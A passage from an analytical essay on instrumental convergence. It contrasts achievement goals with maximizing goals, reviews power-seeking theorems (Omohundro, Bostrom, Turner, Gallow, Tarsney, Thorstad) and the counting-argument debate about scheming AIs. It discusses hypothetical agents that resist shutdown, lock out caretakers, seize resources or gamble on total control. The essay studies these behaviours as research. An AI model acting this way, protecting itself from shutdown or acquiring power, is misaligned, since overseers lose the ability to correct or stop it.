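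Omohundro partly conceded this. One of his 2009 slides has the heading "Fully Rational Behavior is too expensive", and he said in the 2008 talk that a system will remove its irrationalities if doing so doesn't use too many resources. He then proceeded "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". His argument therefore supports the claim that AIs tend to become more consistent, at least where inconsistency wastes a lot of resources, but it doesn't establish that every AI ends up with a complete utility function.

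An agent may also avoid such losses without having a utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two options. Take a robot that prefers chess against a strong opponent to chess against a weak one, but has no preference between checkers and either of them. No utility function fits, because checkers would need the same number as both kinds of chess, and those need different numbers. A trader might try to exploit this by offering checkers in place of the strong opponent, and then the weak opponent in place of checkers, which would leave the robot with something worse than it had at the start. The robot can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. It then accepts checkers and refuses the weak opponent. It has to remember what it gave up, but it doesn't need a rate of exchange between chess and checkers, just as Simon's job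 seeker didn't need one between salary and climate.

The third gap, which matters most for the difference between the two kinds of goal, is that an agent can satisfy the theorem completely and still have an achievement goal. A utility function with only the values 1 and 0 produces no circular preferences and, combined with consistent probabilities, leaves nothing for a bookmaker to exploit. The theorem can require the robot to weigh chess against checkers consistently, but not to value a second win. Omohundro introduced the number of games himself when he chose it as his example of a utility function.

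Omohundro (2013) kept that choice in *Rational agents have universal drives*, which describes a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games. It even has a reason to kill a person who keeps trying, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has a reason to rob banks to pay for chess tutors, and it would resist anyone who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

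A designer might well have scored the robot by the share of its games that it wins. The robot would then gain nothing from playing more games, and switching it off between games would not lower its score. A faster computer might still help it win the games it does play. If the goal is to win one game, unplugging the robot after that game does not affect whether it met the goal.

Omohundro argued in 2007 that the drives appear in a system "if its goals are improved by having more resources". He thought designers could try to counter the acquisition drive with goals that limit resource use, but he expected the pressure to acquire resources to remain. His expectation is plausible for an agent that maximizes the probability of success, like the broomstick, but less plausible for one that accepts a plan as good enough.

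### Paperclips

Bostrom had already used an example with no upper limit in his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. More paperclips are always better, so no number counts as success, and the work ends only when nothing is left to convert or someone stops it. The later example of exactly one million paperclips tests what happens when the goal has a limit.

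Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general argument its best-known form, the thesis of instrumental convergence. A subgoal is convergent, on his definition, if attaining it makes it likelier that an agent's goal is "realized", and if this holds for many different goals in many different situations. For a goal G and a subgoal v, the definition amounts to

P(G is realized | the agent attains v) > P(G is realized | the agent does not attain v)

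This wording fits an achievement goal exactly. The Riemann hypothesis is either proved or not, and more computers make a proof more likely. The wording doesn't fit Bostrom's own paperclip maximizer, because "as many as possible" has no natural point at which the goal counts as realized. If expected utility replaces the probability, the definition covers both kinds of goal.

In the same paper, Bostrom gives three examples of simple final goals, which differ in whether the AI can finish and how much it has reason to use. An AI that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay can finish when it reaches the last grain. One that calculates the digits of pi indefinitely never finishes, though the goal as worded doesn't require it to go faster. One that maximizes the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the whole region its actions can ever affect, has a reason to use everything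 in that region. Bostrom didn't need to distinguish these goals, since he was showing that intelligence can serve almost any goal. But the sand counter needs far fewer resources than the others, unless it keeps recounting to remove any remaining doubt about the total.

His case for self-preservation depends on time more than on quantity. An agent has a reason to survive if its goal extends into the future and it could help achieve that goal later. An AI halfway through counting the sand on the beach has this reason, as does the paperclip maximizer. The counting AI loses it once it has finished the count and is certain of the result.

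*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, from the same period, sets aside learning systems whose only goal is to maximize a reward signal, because such a system might take control of the signal itself. It defines the goals of a future AI as "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". These goals still concern states, but the function can rank them in any number of grades.

### A complaint and a change of words

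K. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, contributed a line of praise to Yudkowsky's 2001 paper, but by 2019 he thought the field had started from the wrong model. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), he complained that studies of superintelligence typically assume a rational agent directed by a utility function, an abstraction that began as "an idealized model of human decision makers". He proposed looking at how developers produce and use AI systems. He argued that a large collection of services, such as translation, design and the development of further services, could do everything people expect of a superintelligence while each service had a bounded task.

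Drexler did not deny that AI systems could be consistent in the economists' sense, but he pointed out that trivial agents can easily satisfy the theorem's conditions and that high intelligence does not imply optimizing a utility function of broad scope. He also argued that not all goals lead to the convergent subgoals. These points concern what the goal covers, which the theorem leaves open. They don't show that every bounded task is safe, and his report includes a chapter on the risks of AI services.

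As a historical claim, his complaint fits Omohundro well, although Omohundro knew that the model described people poorly. In 2007 he called it ironic that economists named their rational agent *Homo economicus*, and predicted that the theory would describe AIs much better than it describes humans. Simon had likewise rejected it as a model of human choice in 1955, before he went on to write programs that stop at the first solution.

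The complaint fits Yudkowsky's work less well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, where steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. The language is very close to that of the 2001 paper, in which goal-oriented behavior "steers the world" toward a state or a describable set of states. Because the outcome can be anything, a thermostat, a robot that fetches one box and a paperclip maximizer all steer, as does a driver who goes to the airport and then parks. Someone who argues from steering to danger therefore has to add a claim about the outcome, how the agent chooses among routes to it, or both.

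| Text or example | What counts as success | Ranking of outcomes | When the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | The purpose people put into the machine | By points in the war game, otherwise open | When the action is complete |
| Minsky's Riemann example | A valid proof | All valid proofs are equal | When the program has a proof |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | The world matches a description | By desirability | Depends on the supergoal |
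| Omohundro, 2007, first chess system | Becoming a good player | Open | Open |
| Omohundro, 2013, chess robot | No threshold | By number of wins against good players | Never, while it can still win games |
| Bostrom, 2003 | No threshold | By number of paperclips | When nothing is left to convert |
| Bostrom, 2012, definition | The goal is realized | By the chance of that | Depends on the goal |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | The chosen outcome | Open | Depends on the outcome |

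### Borrowed or merely similar?

The best-documented line of influence runs from economics through Omohundro to Bostrom. Omohundro names John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who dealt with known probabilities, and Leonard Savage, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who extended their theory to personal estimates of probability. His 2008 talk mentions neither GPS nor STRIPS. In a footnote, Bostrom calls Omohundro's two papers pioneering and says their underlying idea is the same as his, though he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge.

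Minsky's 1961 survey "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" discusses GPS, which is evidence that he knew the planning tradition well. But his Riemann example is known mainly through other people's retellings, which don't show where he got it, and an AI researcher hardly needed GPS to think of proving a theorem as a goal.

Yudkowsky's network of subgoals looks even more like GPS. One of his examples is getting into a car to drive to work, which recalls the parent who needs a car to reach the nursery school. He expected readers to notice the likeness, and next to his diagram of goals in boxes he told them not to worry about its "classical-AI look", because a box might stand for a mass of memories and experiences instead of a single data structure. This shows that he knew the older style and wanted to keep some distance from it. It isn't evidence that he took the idea of subgoals from GPS,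 since people were breaking errands into steps long before programs did.

Bostrom defines intelligence as roughly skill at prediction, planning and "means-ends reasoning", which echoes the name of GPS's method. But philosophers had discussed reasoning from ends to means for centuries, and he draws his comparison with David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. In GPS, means-ends analysis was a particular procedure, with a table of differences and an order in which to remove them. Bostrom's phrase covers any skill at finding what works, including methods that never compare the present state with the goal.

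## Do the risk arguments need an agent that maximizes?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for some of the same subgoals. Its best-known illustrations are machines that can always do more, like the paperclip maximizer. But a planner with an achievement goal has subgoals too. When STRIPS planned to turn on the light, standing on a box became a subgoal because the operator for the switch required it. Any unmet precondition that a planner sets out to satisfy is an instrumental goal, and the planner can adopt it without a utility function.

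### Four destinations and an empty battery

A delivery robot with an empty battery is in a storeroom beside its charger, with a parcel to deliver. The parcel may need to go to the office, the workshop, the kitchen or the library. The robot can't drive until its battery is charged. Whatever the destination, the shortest plan has four steps: charge the battery, pick up the parcel, drive there and put the parcel down.

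A *landmark* is a fact, such as "the battery is charged", that must be true at some point in every plan that solves a given problem. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2004), Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia proposed ways to find and use landmarks. They broke a planning problem into smaller ones by making the landmarks intermediate goals, as *The LAMA Planner* (2014) explains.

A fact that is false at the start is a landmark if removing every operator that adds it leaves the problem with no solution. Checking this can be as hard as planning itself, so a program may use the delete relaxation, in which operators never delete facts. If the relaxed problem has no solution without those operators, neither does the real one, so the fact is a landmark.

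Charging is a convergent subgoal across the four deliveries, and the robot needs only an achievement goal to pursue it. But charging is a landmark only in some problems. If the goal were to have the parcel in the storeroom, where it already is, the robot would not need to charge.

By contrast, no operator requires a spare battery, so no shortest plan includes one. A planner that accepts the first valid plan might still pack a spare, just as STRIPS added an unnecessary climb, but the goal gives it no reason to.

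Now suppose that each battery fails independently 10 percent of the time, and that the delivery succeeds if at least one battery works.

| Spare batteries | Chance of success | Gain from the last spare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | – |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |

Agents with the same achievement goal can differ in how many spares they take. An agent that maximizes its chance of success takes as many as it can carry, but if each spare reduces its utility by 0.01, it takes only one. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success also needs one spare, while an agent that accepts 85 percent needs none.

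A maximizing objective can give the robot a reason to take spares even if batteries never fail. Suppose each battery lasts for ten deliveries and the robot must deliver as many parcels as possible from an endless supply. Each spare then lets the robot deliver ten more parcels, no matter how many spares it already has.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, charging the battery is necessary for any delivery, whereas a spare battery may make one delivery more likely or make more deliveries possible. Showing that an agent needs to charge therefore doesn't show that it has a reason to collect spares.

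### Protecting the off switch

The robot can't deliver anything while it is off, so "the robot is on" is a precondition of all its actions. That alone doesn't lead a STRIPS planner to protect the robot, because the planner never finds a difference to remove. The precondition is true at the start, and under the STRIPS assumption it stays true unless one of the robot's own actions deletes it.

The planner can protect the robot's operation only if its model also includes something that could turn the robot off, such as a caretaker who makes rounds at a set time, and an action that would prevent this, such as locking the door. If each step takes a minute and the caretaker comes after ten minutes, the four-step plan is already complete and locking the door serves no purpose. But if the caretaker comes after two minutes and a locked door is the only protection, "the door is locked" is a landmark.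 A planner that can represent the caretaker's visit will then lock the door for the same reason that it charges the battery.

This form of resistance to shutdown does not require maximization. It ends when the parcel is delivered, unless the agent doubts that it succeeded or has to keep the parcel in place. It can end sooner, because agents can have desires about what happens after they are gone, as Gallow assumes in *Instrumental Divergence* and made explicit in an online discussion. For example, a robot that puts the parcel on a conveyor belt need not survive until the parcel arrives.

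The same analysis applies to protecting a goal from change. In STRIPS, the goal was a formula outside the modelled state, so operators could not alter it and the planner could not plan to protect it. An agent can plan to prevent a change to its goal only if it has a model of that goal and of how someone might change it.

### A cheap lunch

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of an agent that gathers resources. The agent is close to a classical planner. It chooses a finite sequence of actions that ends with HALT, knows the result of every action and cares only about the final state. But it doesn't accept just any sequence that meets a goal condition. It picks one with the highest utility:

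chosen sequence = argmax U(final state), over all feasible sequences

The model divides the universe into regions and adds up their utilities to get the total. An agent is *indifferent* to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. It may still have reason to take the region's resources, because they can make new actions possible elsewhere.

A *cheap lunch* is a course of action in one region that preserves the resources it uses and at some point produces more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build but later generate more than that. Their lemma starts with a strategy that gains nothing from a region to which the agent is indifferent. If the agent adds a cheap lunch there, using only resources that the original strategy leaves idle, the new strategy is still feasible because the extra resources don't prevent any other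 action. It has the same utility because the agent is indifferent to changes in the region.

The lemma proves that taking the resources does not make the result any worse for the agent. If the original strategy was optimal, some strategy that takes them is equally good. The lemma doesn't prove that the agent *will* take them, because the agent may choose either strategy.

A stronger theorem shows that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region if those resources allow the agent to achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state can make to the agent's utility.

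An achievement goal makes this condition much harder to meet. An agent that can reach the goal without the region's resources already has the highest possible utility, so the stronger theorem applies only if the goal is impossible without them, as in the earlier case of the empty battery.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a universe made of bits. An agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which leaves a useless X. It can also use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose region A contains four 0s and region H contains four unburned bits. The agent cares only about the 1s in A.

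| Instruction for region A | Best result without region H | Bits it must burn in H |
|---|---|---|
| At least two 1s | Two 1s, after burning the other two bits | 0 |
| At least three 1s | Two 1s | 2 |
| As many 1s as possible | Two 1s | 4 |

An agent whose achievement goal requires only two 1s can leave H alone and has no reason to strip it. But the goal doesn't protect H, because by the lemma a plan that burns every bit in H is just as good as one that leaves H alone.

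Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that plentiful energy in space is no reason to ignore the energy on Earth, unless collecting it takes more energy than it yields. The reply works well if the agent can always use more energy. But an agent whose goal takes a fixed amount may get enough elsewhere, in which case Tipler's argument still has some force.

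They acknowledge that their agent stands outside its environment, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely, for example as a state after which its actions have no effect. The theorems therefore support a claim about resources better than one about survival.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that a designer could give the region where people live a high weight, so that the agent would move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had argued that their agent rearranges even a region it values to suit its own utility function, which may not match what the inhabitants want. Thorstad replies that the theorems don't support the additional claim that human and machine preferences are likely to differ. He is right about the theorems, but a high weight isn't enough for his proposal, because the designer also has to specify what is good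 for the people in the region.

### Most reward functions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what one agent will do with a given utility function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead ask what is best under most of the utility functions an agent might have. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and, at every step, receives a reward that depends on its current state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

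They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, across many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest total reward that the agent can expect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the reward for the state it is already in, and the fraction converts the total to a value per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in forever has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With nine such states to choose from, the power is 9/10.

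Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any reward function, swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting the versions that favor each choice. Suppose an agent can stay forever in any one of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and its reward is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. The reward of 1 can go to any of the ten states, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in nine of the ten versions.

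Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result. Suppose one action offers options that match all of another's, though they may involve different states, and possibly offers more. The first action then tends to be optimal under at least as many of the swapped reward functions as the second. This holds for every discount rate, but only in environments with suitable symmetries. A second theorem covers more environments but assumes an agent that maximizes its *average* reward over unlimited time. Such an agent tends to end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run possibilities. It therefore tends to avoid shutdown, which usually offers only one long-run possibility.

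A reward of 1 in a single state is almost an achievement goal, so the theorems don't depend on unlimited quantities. But a goal condition usually covers many states. If it covers five of the ten states, shutdown is among them in half of the possible conditions, and the agent then has no reason to avoid it. The delivery robot's goal is satisfied when the parcel is in the office, even if the robot is off, so shutdown matters only if it happens before the delivery.

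The theorem about shutdown also depends on the agent looking far enough ahead to use its options. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state. If the rewards of all states come from the same random distribution, a next state that leads to many options is no more likely to have the highest reward than one that leads to none.

Turner and colleagues also note that their theorems cover only optimal behavior in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and that a robot that avoids staying in a state forever may still pass through it. They only conjecture that agents with little discounting would gather resources at the expense of others.

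### Random choosers and satisficers

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the assumption of optimal behavior. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player either is killed by a ghost or survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four.

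The agent's decision rule doesn't have to maximize. Turner and Tadepalli call a rule *retargetable* from death to survival if some rearrangement of its settings turns every setting that favors death into one that favors survival. They prove that at least as many of a retargetable rule's settings favor survival as favor death. If there are n such rearrangements and their results never overlap, at least n times as many settings favor survival as favor death. One of their example rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random. A rule that always picks death is not retargetable, because no setting changes its choice.

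A satisficer passes this test too. Suppose it accepts any outcome with a utility of at least 5 and picks at random between the two that qualify. It favors survival in two of the six assignments and death in none, and is equally likely to live or die in the other four.

The result applies broadly because it depends mainly on the number of outcomes. Averaged over the six assignments, the maximizer, the satisficer and the random chooser all die one time in three, since death is one of three outcomes. But if survival took effort, a maximizer that wanted the apple would work to get past the ghost, while a random chooser would not reliably do so. A tendency to end up with more options is therefore weaker than seeking power in the everyday sense, which includes overcoming obstacles to gain power.

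*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the result to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes. It predicts that trained agents will tend to seek power for most settings of their reward function, insofar as they optimize the reward they were trained on. The argument also relies on the premise that gaining power lets a real-world agent bring about far more outcomes.

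### Is the pull toward power weak?

Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom had joined. Even if power is useful to have, it doesn't follow that it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take time and might fail. Similarly, a machine that only has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

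Some people reply that a superintelligent machine would need much less effort to gain power. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

To test whether a superintelligence would seek power without such assumptions, Gallow imagines one called Sia, whose desires are random. Each possible world has a value for Sia, and learning the value of one world reveals nothing about the value of another. In a single choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one of them is to seize power.

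Gallow does find some biases when there are more options or several stages. If the values follow a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Sia also tends to preserve its desires and to keep later choices open. Suppose Sia can take a prize now or wait and choose from nine others later. If each of the ten prizes is equally likely to be its favorite, it waits nine times out of ten.

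An agent that tends to keep its choices open may still risk its life. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if Sia survives. Because roulette may lead to many further choices, Sia is more likely to prefer it to safety if Sia's desires are random. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but gives only weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. His finding about preserving desires is also open to dispute, since Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

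Random desires in Gallow's sense are very unlike an achievement goal. The goal "the parcel is in the office" gives the same value to every world in which the parcel is there. Sia would assign separate values to a delivery with a spare battery and a delivery without one, so it would be as likely to refuse the spare as to take it. An agent that cares only about the parcel, and maximizes its chance of delivering it, takes the spare. We can therefore infer little from Gallow's even odds about agents whose goals ignore most details of the world. But it is hard to predict what such agents will do without knowing which details they ignore.

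Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to the thesis. He treats an agent's power as the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If position A offers every lottery that position B offers and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A than B. If A extends B's range in every direction, so that the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, the agent is virtually certain to choose A.

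Survival fits this account because a dead agent has only one lottery, which a living agent can usually also get by doing nothing. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it. Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, just as birthday candles are useful if they cost nothing. Tarsney replies that his results also have consequences for choices that have a downside. When a stronger position extends the range in every direction, an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

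Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, but he allows for achievement goals, since utility may have only two values. His strongest result doesn't apply to a planner that can already guarantee success. Greater power can't improve on a zero probability of failure, so the robot with one reliable battery has no reason to seek more.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. The table shows the best chance of success for two achievement goals.

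| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 1 | 11/12 |
| One particular outcome | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Which position gives an agent more useful power depends on how demanding its goal is. An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while an agent with a more demanding goal prefers to make the one good outcome more likely.

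The difference disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better than absolute power, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney expects his results to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky. But even an agent that could gain absolute power has less reason to try if its prospects are already very good.

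Whether an agent should gamble on taking control depends heavily on the type of goal it has. Suppose an attempt guarantees success if it works and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. An agent with a 99 percent chance of delivering its parcel should try only if the attempt is more than 99 percent likely to work. An agent with a 1 percent chance of proving a difficult theorem should try if the attempt is more than 1 percent likely to work. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips, and which can make 100 for certain or 10³⁰ with full control, should try if the chance is better than 1 in 10²⁸. An achievement goal therefore discourages such gambles only if the agent can probably reach it by ordinary means.

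### From seeking power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power can be useful for many goals, but says an argument for catastrophe must also show that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad achieve his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may want power without wanting to destroy every rival.

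Thorstad's bank example relies on an agent with several goals that limit one another. An achievement goal alone provides no such limits. His argument is therefore a better defense of agents that have learned many human concerns than of the simple planners in the theorems.

He also objects to the way Turner and colleagues count states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, most of the swapped reward functions will favor going there. If we accept this result, there is an easy way to make an agent harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either.

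We may also learn little about any actual agent by counting swapped reward functions. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone can write down a reward function that swaps the values he gives these two acts, but that doesn't mean he might easily have ended up with it.

Turner and Tadepalli offer a partial answer. They expect useful training methods to be highly retargetable, because people want to direct them at many tasks. If so, these methods really could produce the alternative goals. However, designers choose the target and, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, usually try to specify a good reward function. A count that treats all the swapped versions equally leaves out that effort. A forecast based on the count also requires evidence about how training goes wrong.

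Thorstad offers some evidence that it may not go badly wrong. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider infecting people with tumors to speed up the research. This shows that it could recognize the moral objection, but an answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a system will act when it has a task to complete.

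Tarsney doesn't claim to have closed the gap that Thorstad describes. He leaves open whether aligning AI systems with human values will be difficult, and whether the goals of real systems will resemble random ones. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. But he adds that even a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

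### What an achievement goal can support

The risk arguments combine several predictions about behavior, and only some of them require an agent that maximizes.

| Prediction | Is an achievement goal enough? | What else would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obtains whatever its task requires | Yes | – |
| It may damage things that the goal doesn't mention | Yes | – |
| It prevents a shutdown that would make the task impossible | Yes, if the model includes the shutdown and a way to prevent it | – |
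| It takes spare resources in case something goes wrong | No | Maximizing the chance of success, or a demanding threshold |
| It resists shutdown after the task appears complete | No | Remaining doubt and a rule that maximizes the chance of success, or a goal that extends into the future |
| It always has a use for more resources | No | An unlimited quantity, or maximizing the chance of success when extra effort costs nothing |
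| It risks a likely success for a remote chance of total control | No | A quantity that total control would increase enormously |

An agent can be dangerous without maximizing. If a task can't be done without resources that people need, a planner that accepts any valid plan will take them. It doesn't have to prefer more resources to fewer, because every valid plan includes taking the ones people need.

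A yes-or-no goal can also be demanding if it has to hold for a long time. A robot that only has to put a parcel in the office can finish in four minutes. If it has to keep the parcel there for a hundred years, it has reason to maintain itself, secure a supply of power and stop anyone from taking the parcel or switching the robot off, even though its goal doesn't reward a second parcel.

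## Do trained neural networks plan toward goal states?

People typed in the goals of GPS and STRIPS, and anyone with access to the machine's memory could read them. A neural network is a large set of numerical weights that turns an input into an output, and nobody types a goal into the weights. Developers start with random weights and adjust them through *training*, a long series of small corrections. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a program gives the result a score called a *reward*, and each correction makes the network more likely to repeat actions that led to a higher reward than expected.

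The reward has its effect during training. Afterward, the developers can remove the scoring program and the network will act as before. It therefore doesn't need to contain a number that stands for reward, or a description of the states that earn it. For the robot with one box and three rooms, training could produce something equivalent to this table:

| Robot's position | Action if the box is in the corridor | Action if the box is in the storeroom |
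|---|---|---|
| Office | Go to the corridor | Go to the corridor |
| Corridor | Push the box to the office | Go to the storeroom |
| Storeroom | Go to the corridor | Push the box to the corridor |

These six entries bring the box to the office from every state in which it isn't already there, yet the table contains no goal condition and no search. Someone watching the robot would still say its goal was to get the box to the office, and would predict its moves correctly. If the task changes and the box should go to the storeroom instead, STRIPS needs one new formula, whereas the table needs four new entries.

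### Goal realism and goal reductionism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) named two views of what a trained system's goal is. According to *goal realism*, a goal is a definite part of the system that explains its behavior, like the goal formula in STRIPS. According to *goal reductionism*, which Belrose and Pope defend, talk of goals only summarizes behavior. On this view, a network learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and people may or may not find a goal that sums them up.

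Belrose and Pope mainly target an argument that training is likely to produce a *schemer*, an AI that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. In the version they quote from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, a wide range of goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only fairly specific goals would earn high reward without scheming, so a schemer is more likely unless something favors the specific goals. Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, networks should memorize their training examples and fail on new ones. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though almost every function that fits those 992 gets most of the others wrong.

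Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as a fallback for readers who still think it makes sense to count possible goals. Such counting is most plausible if the goal comes first and determines the behavior. Carlsmith had noted that some analyses treat an AI as having a "goal slot" separate from a "goal-achieving engine", so that putting a new goal in the slot immediately redirects the engine. STRIPS was built this way. Carlsmith also distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness, and a network could be goal-directed without such a division.

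Belrose and Pope think that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot because it would be inefficient. An engine that can serve any goal has to keep information that is irrelevant to the current one, and it can't take shortcuts that suit only a single task. They also argue that a stored objective may be a poor guide to what the whole system does. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many surgical plans, uses a second network to estimate how likely each is to end in a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. Given enough plans, the system would pick one for which the second network's estimate is wrong, such as one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than discover an ingenious way to avoid lawsuits. The example separates the stored objective from the system's behavior, but that behavior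 is still worrying.

Belrose and Pope also give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly every small black dot in its surroundings is a fly, evolution can't favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. They conclude that the frog has no goal precise enough to settle which of the two it aims at.

A reply to their post describes a similar case in a video game, from work by Langosco and colleagues. They trained a network to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in about two percent of the training levels fixed this. The case is a problem for both sides. "It wants the coin" fully matched the network's behavior in training but failed to predict what it did once the coin was moved. But it would be surprising for such a small correction to work if training were equally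 likely to produce any of the goals that fit the examples.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, whereas training selects among settings of the weights, and many settings can produce the same function. One of the replies to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a network with one megabyte of memory. If memorizing the examples takes half of the memory, the other half can hold anything, which leaves about 2 to the power of 4 million possible networks. A simple rule that takes a thousandth of the memory leaves nearly 2 to the power of 8 million. By this count, networks should learn rules rather than memorize examples, and they do. The same count favors goals that take little memory to specify, which may not be the goals people want. But it applies to goals only if the network specifies a goal somewhere, which reductionists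 deny.

Other replies defend internal goals more directly. One notes that at least some people seem to have them, and that presumably some change to a person's brain would make them pursue different goals just as coherently. Another notes that a chess program's moves would fill an enormous table, while "it is trying to win" predicts them in a few words. That is a good reason to use the description, but the robot's table above shows that a description can predict well without being stored. Belrose and Pope also call speculation about inner goals unfalsifiable. A commenter answered that this would be true only if nobody could ever examine a network well enough to check. A May 2026 post titled *Counting arguments in AI safety* returned to the dispute, but by then researchers had begun to look inside networks for plans and goals.

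### Plans inside a box-pushing network

Sokoban is a computer puzzle much like the tasks SRI gave to STRIPS. The player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small grid with walls, but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Like STRIPS planning, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on this game for 250 million steps. Unlike STRIPS with its operators, the network had no explicit model of what each action does. It took in the board, ran three rounds of calculation through three layers, and produced a move.

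Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the next box will leave it, if ever. They looked for these facts with *probes*, simple formulas trained to read information from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. Each probe used the 32 activations that one layer holds for a single square and had only 160 weights, so it could hardly work out a plan by itself. The probes performed far better than similar ones given only the board.

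The decoded facts, drawn as arrows on the board, form paths that connect boxes to targets. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first forms a short path that can't work, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps, the decoded plan matched its later moves increasingly well. STRIPS also combined backward and forward reasoning, but nobody designed this network to do so.

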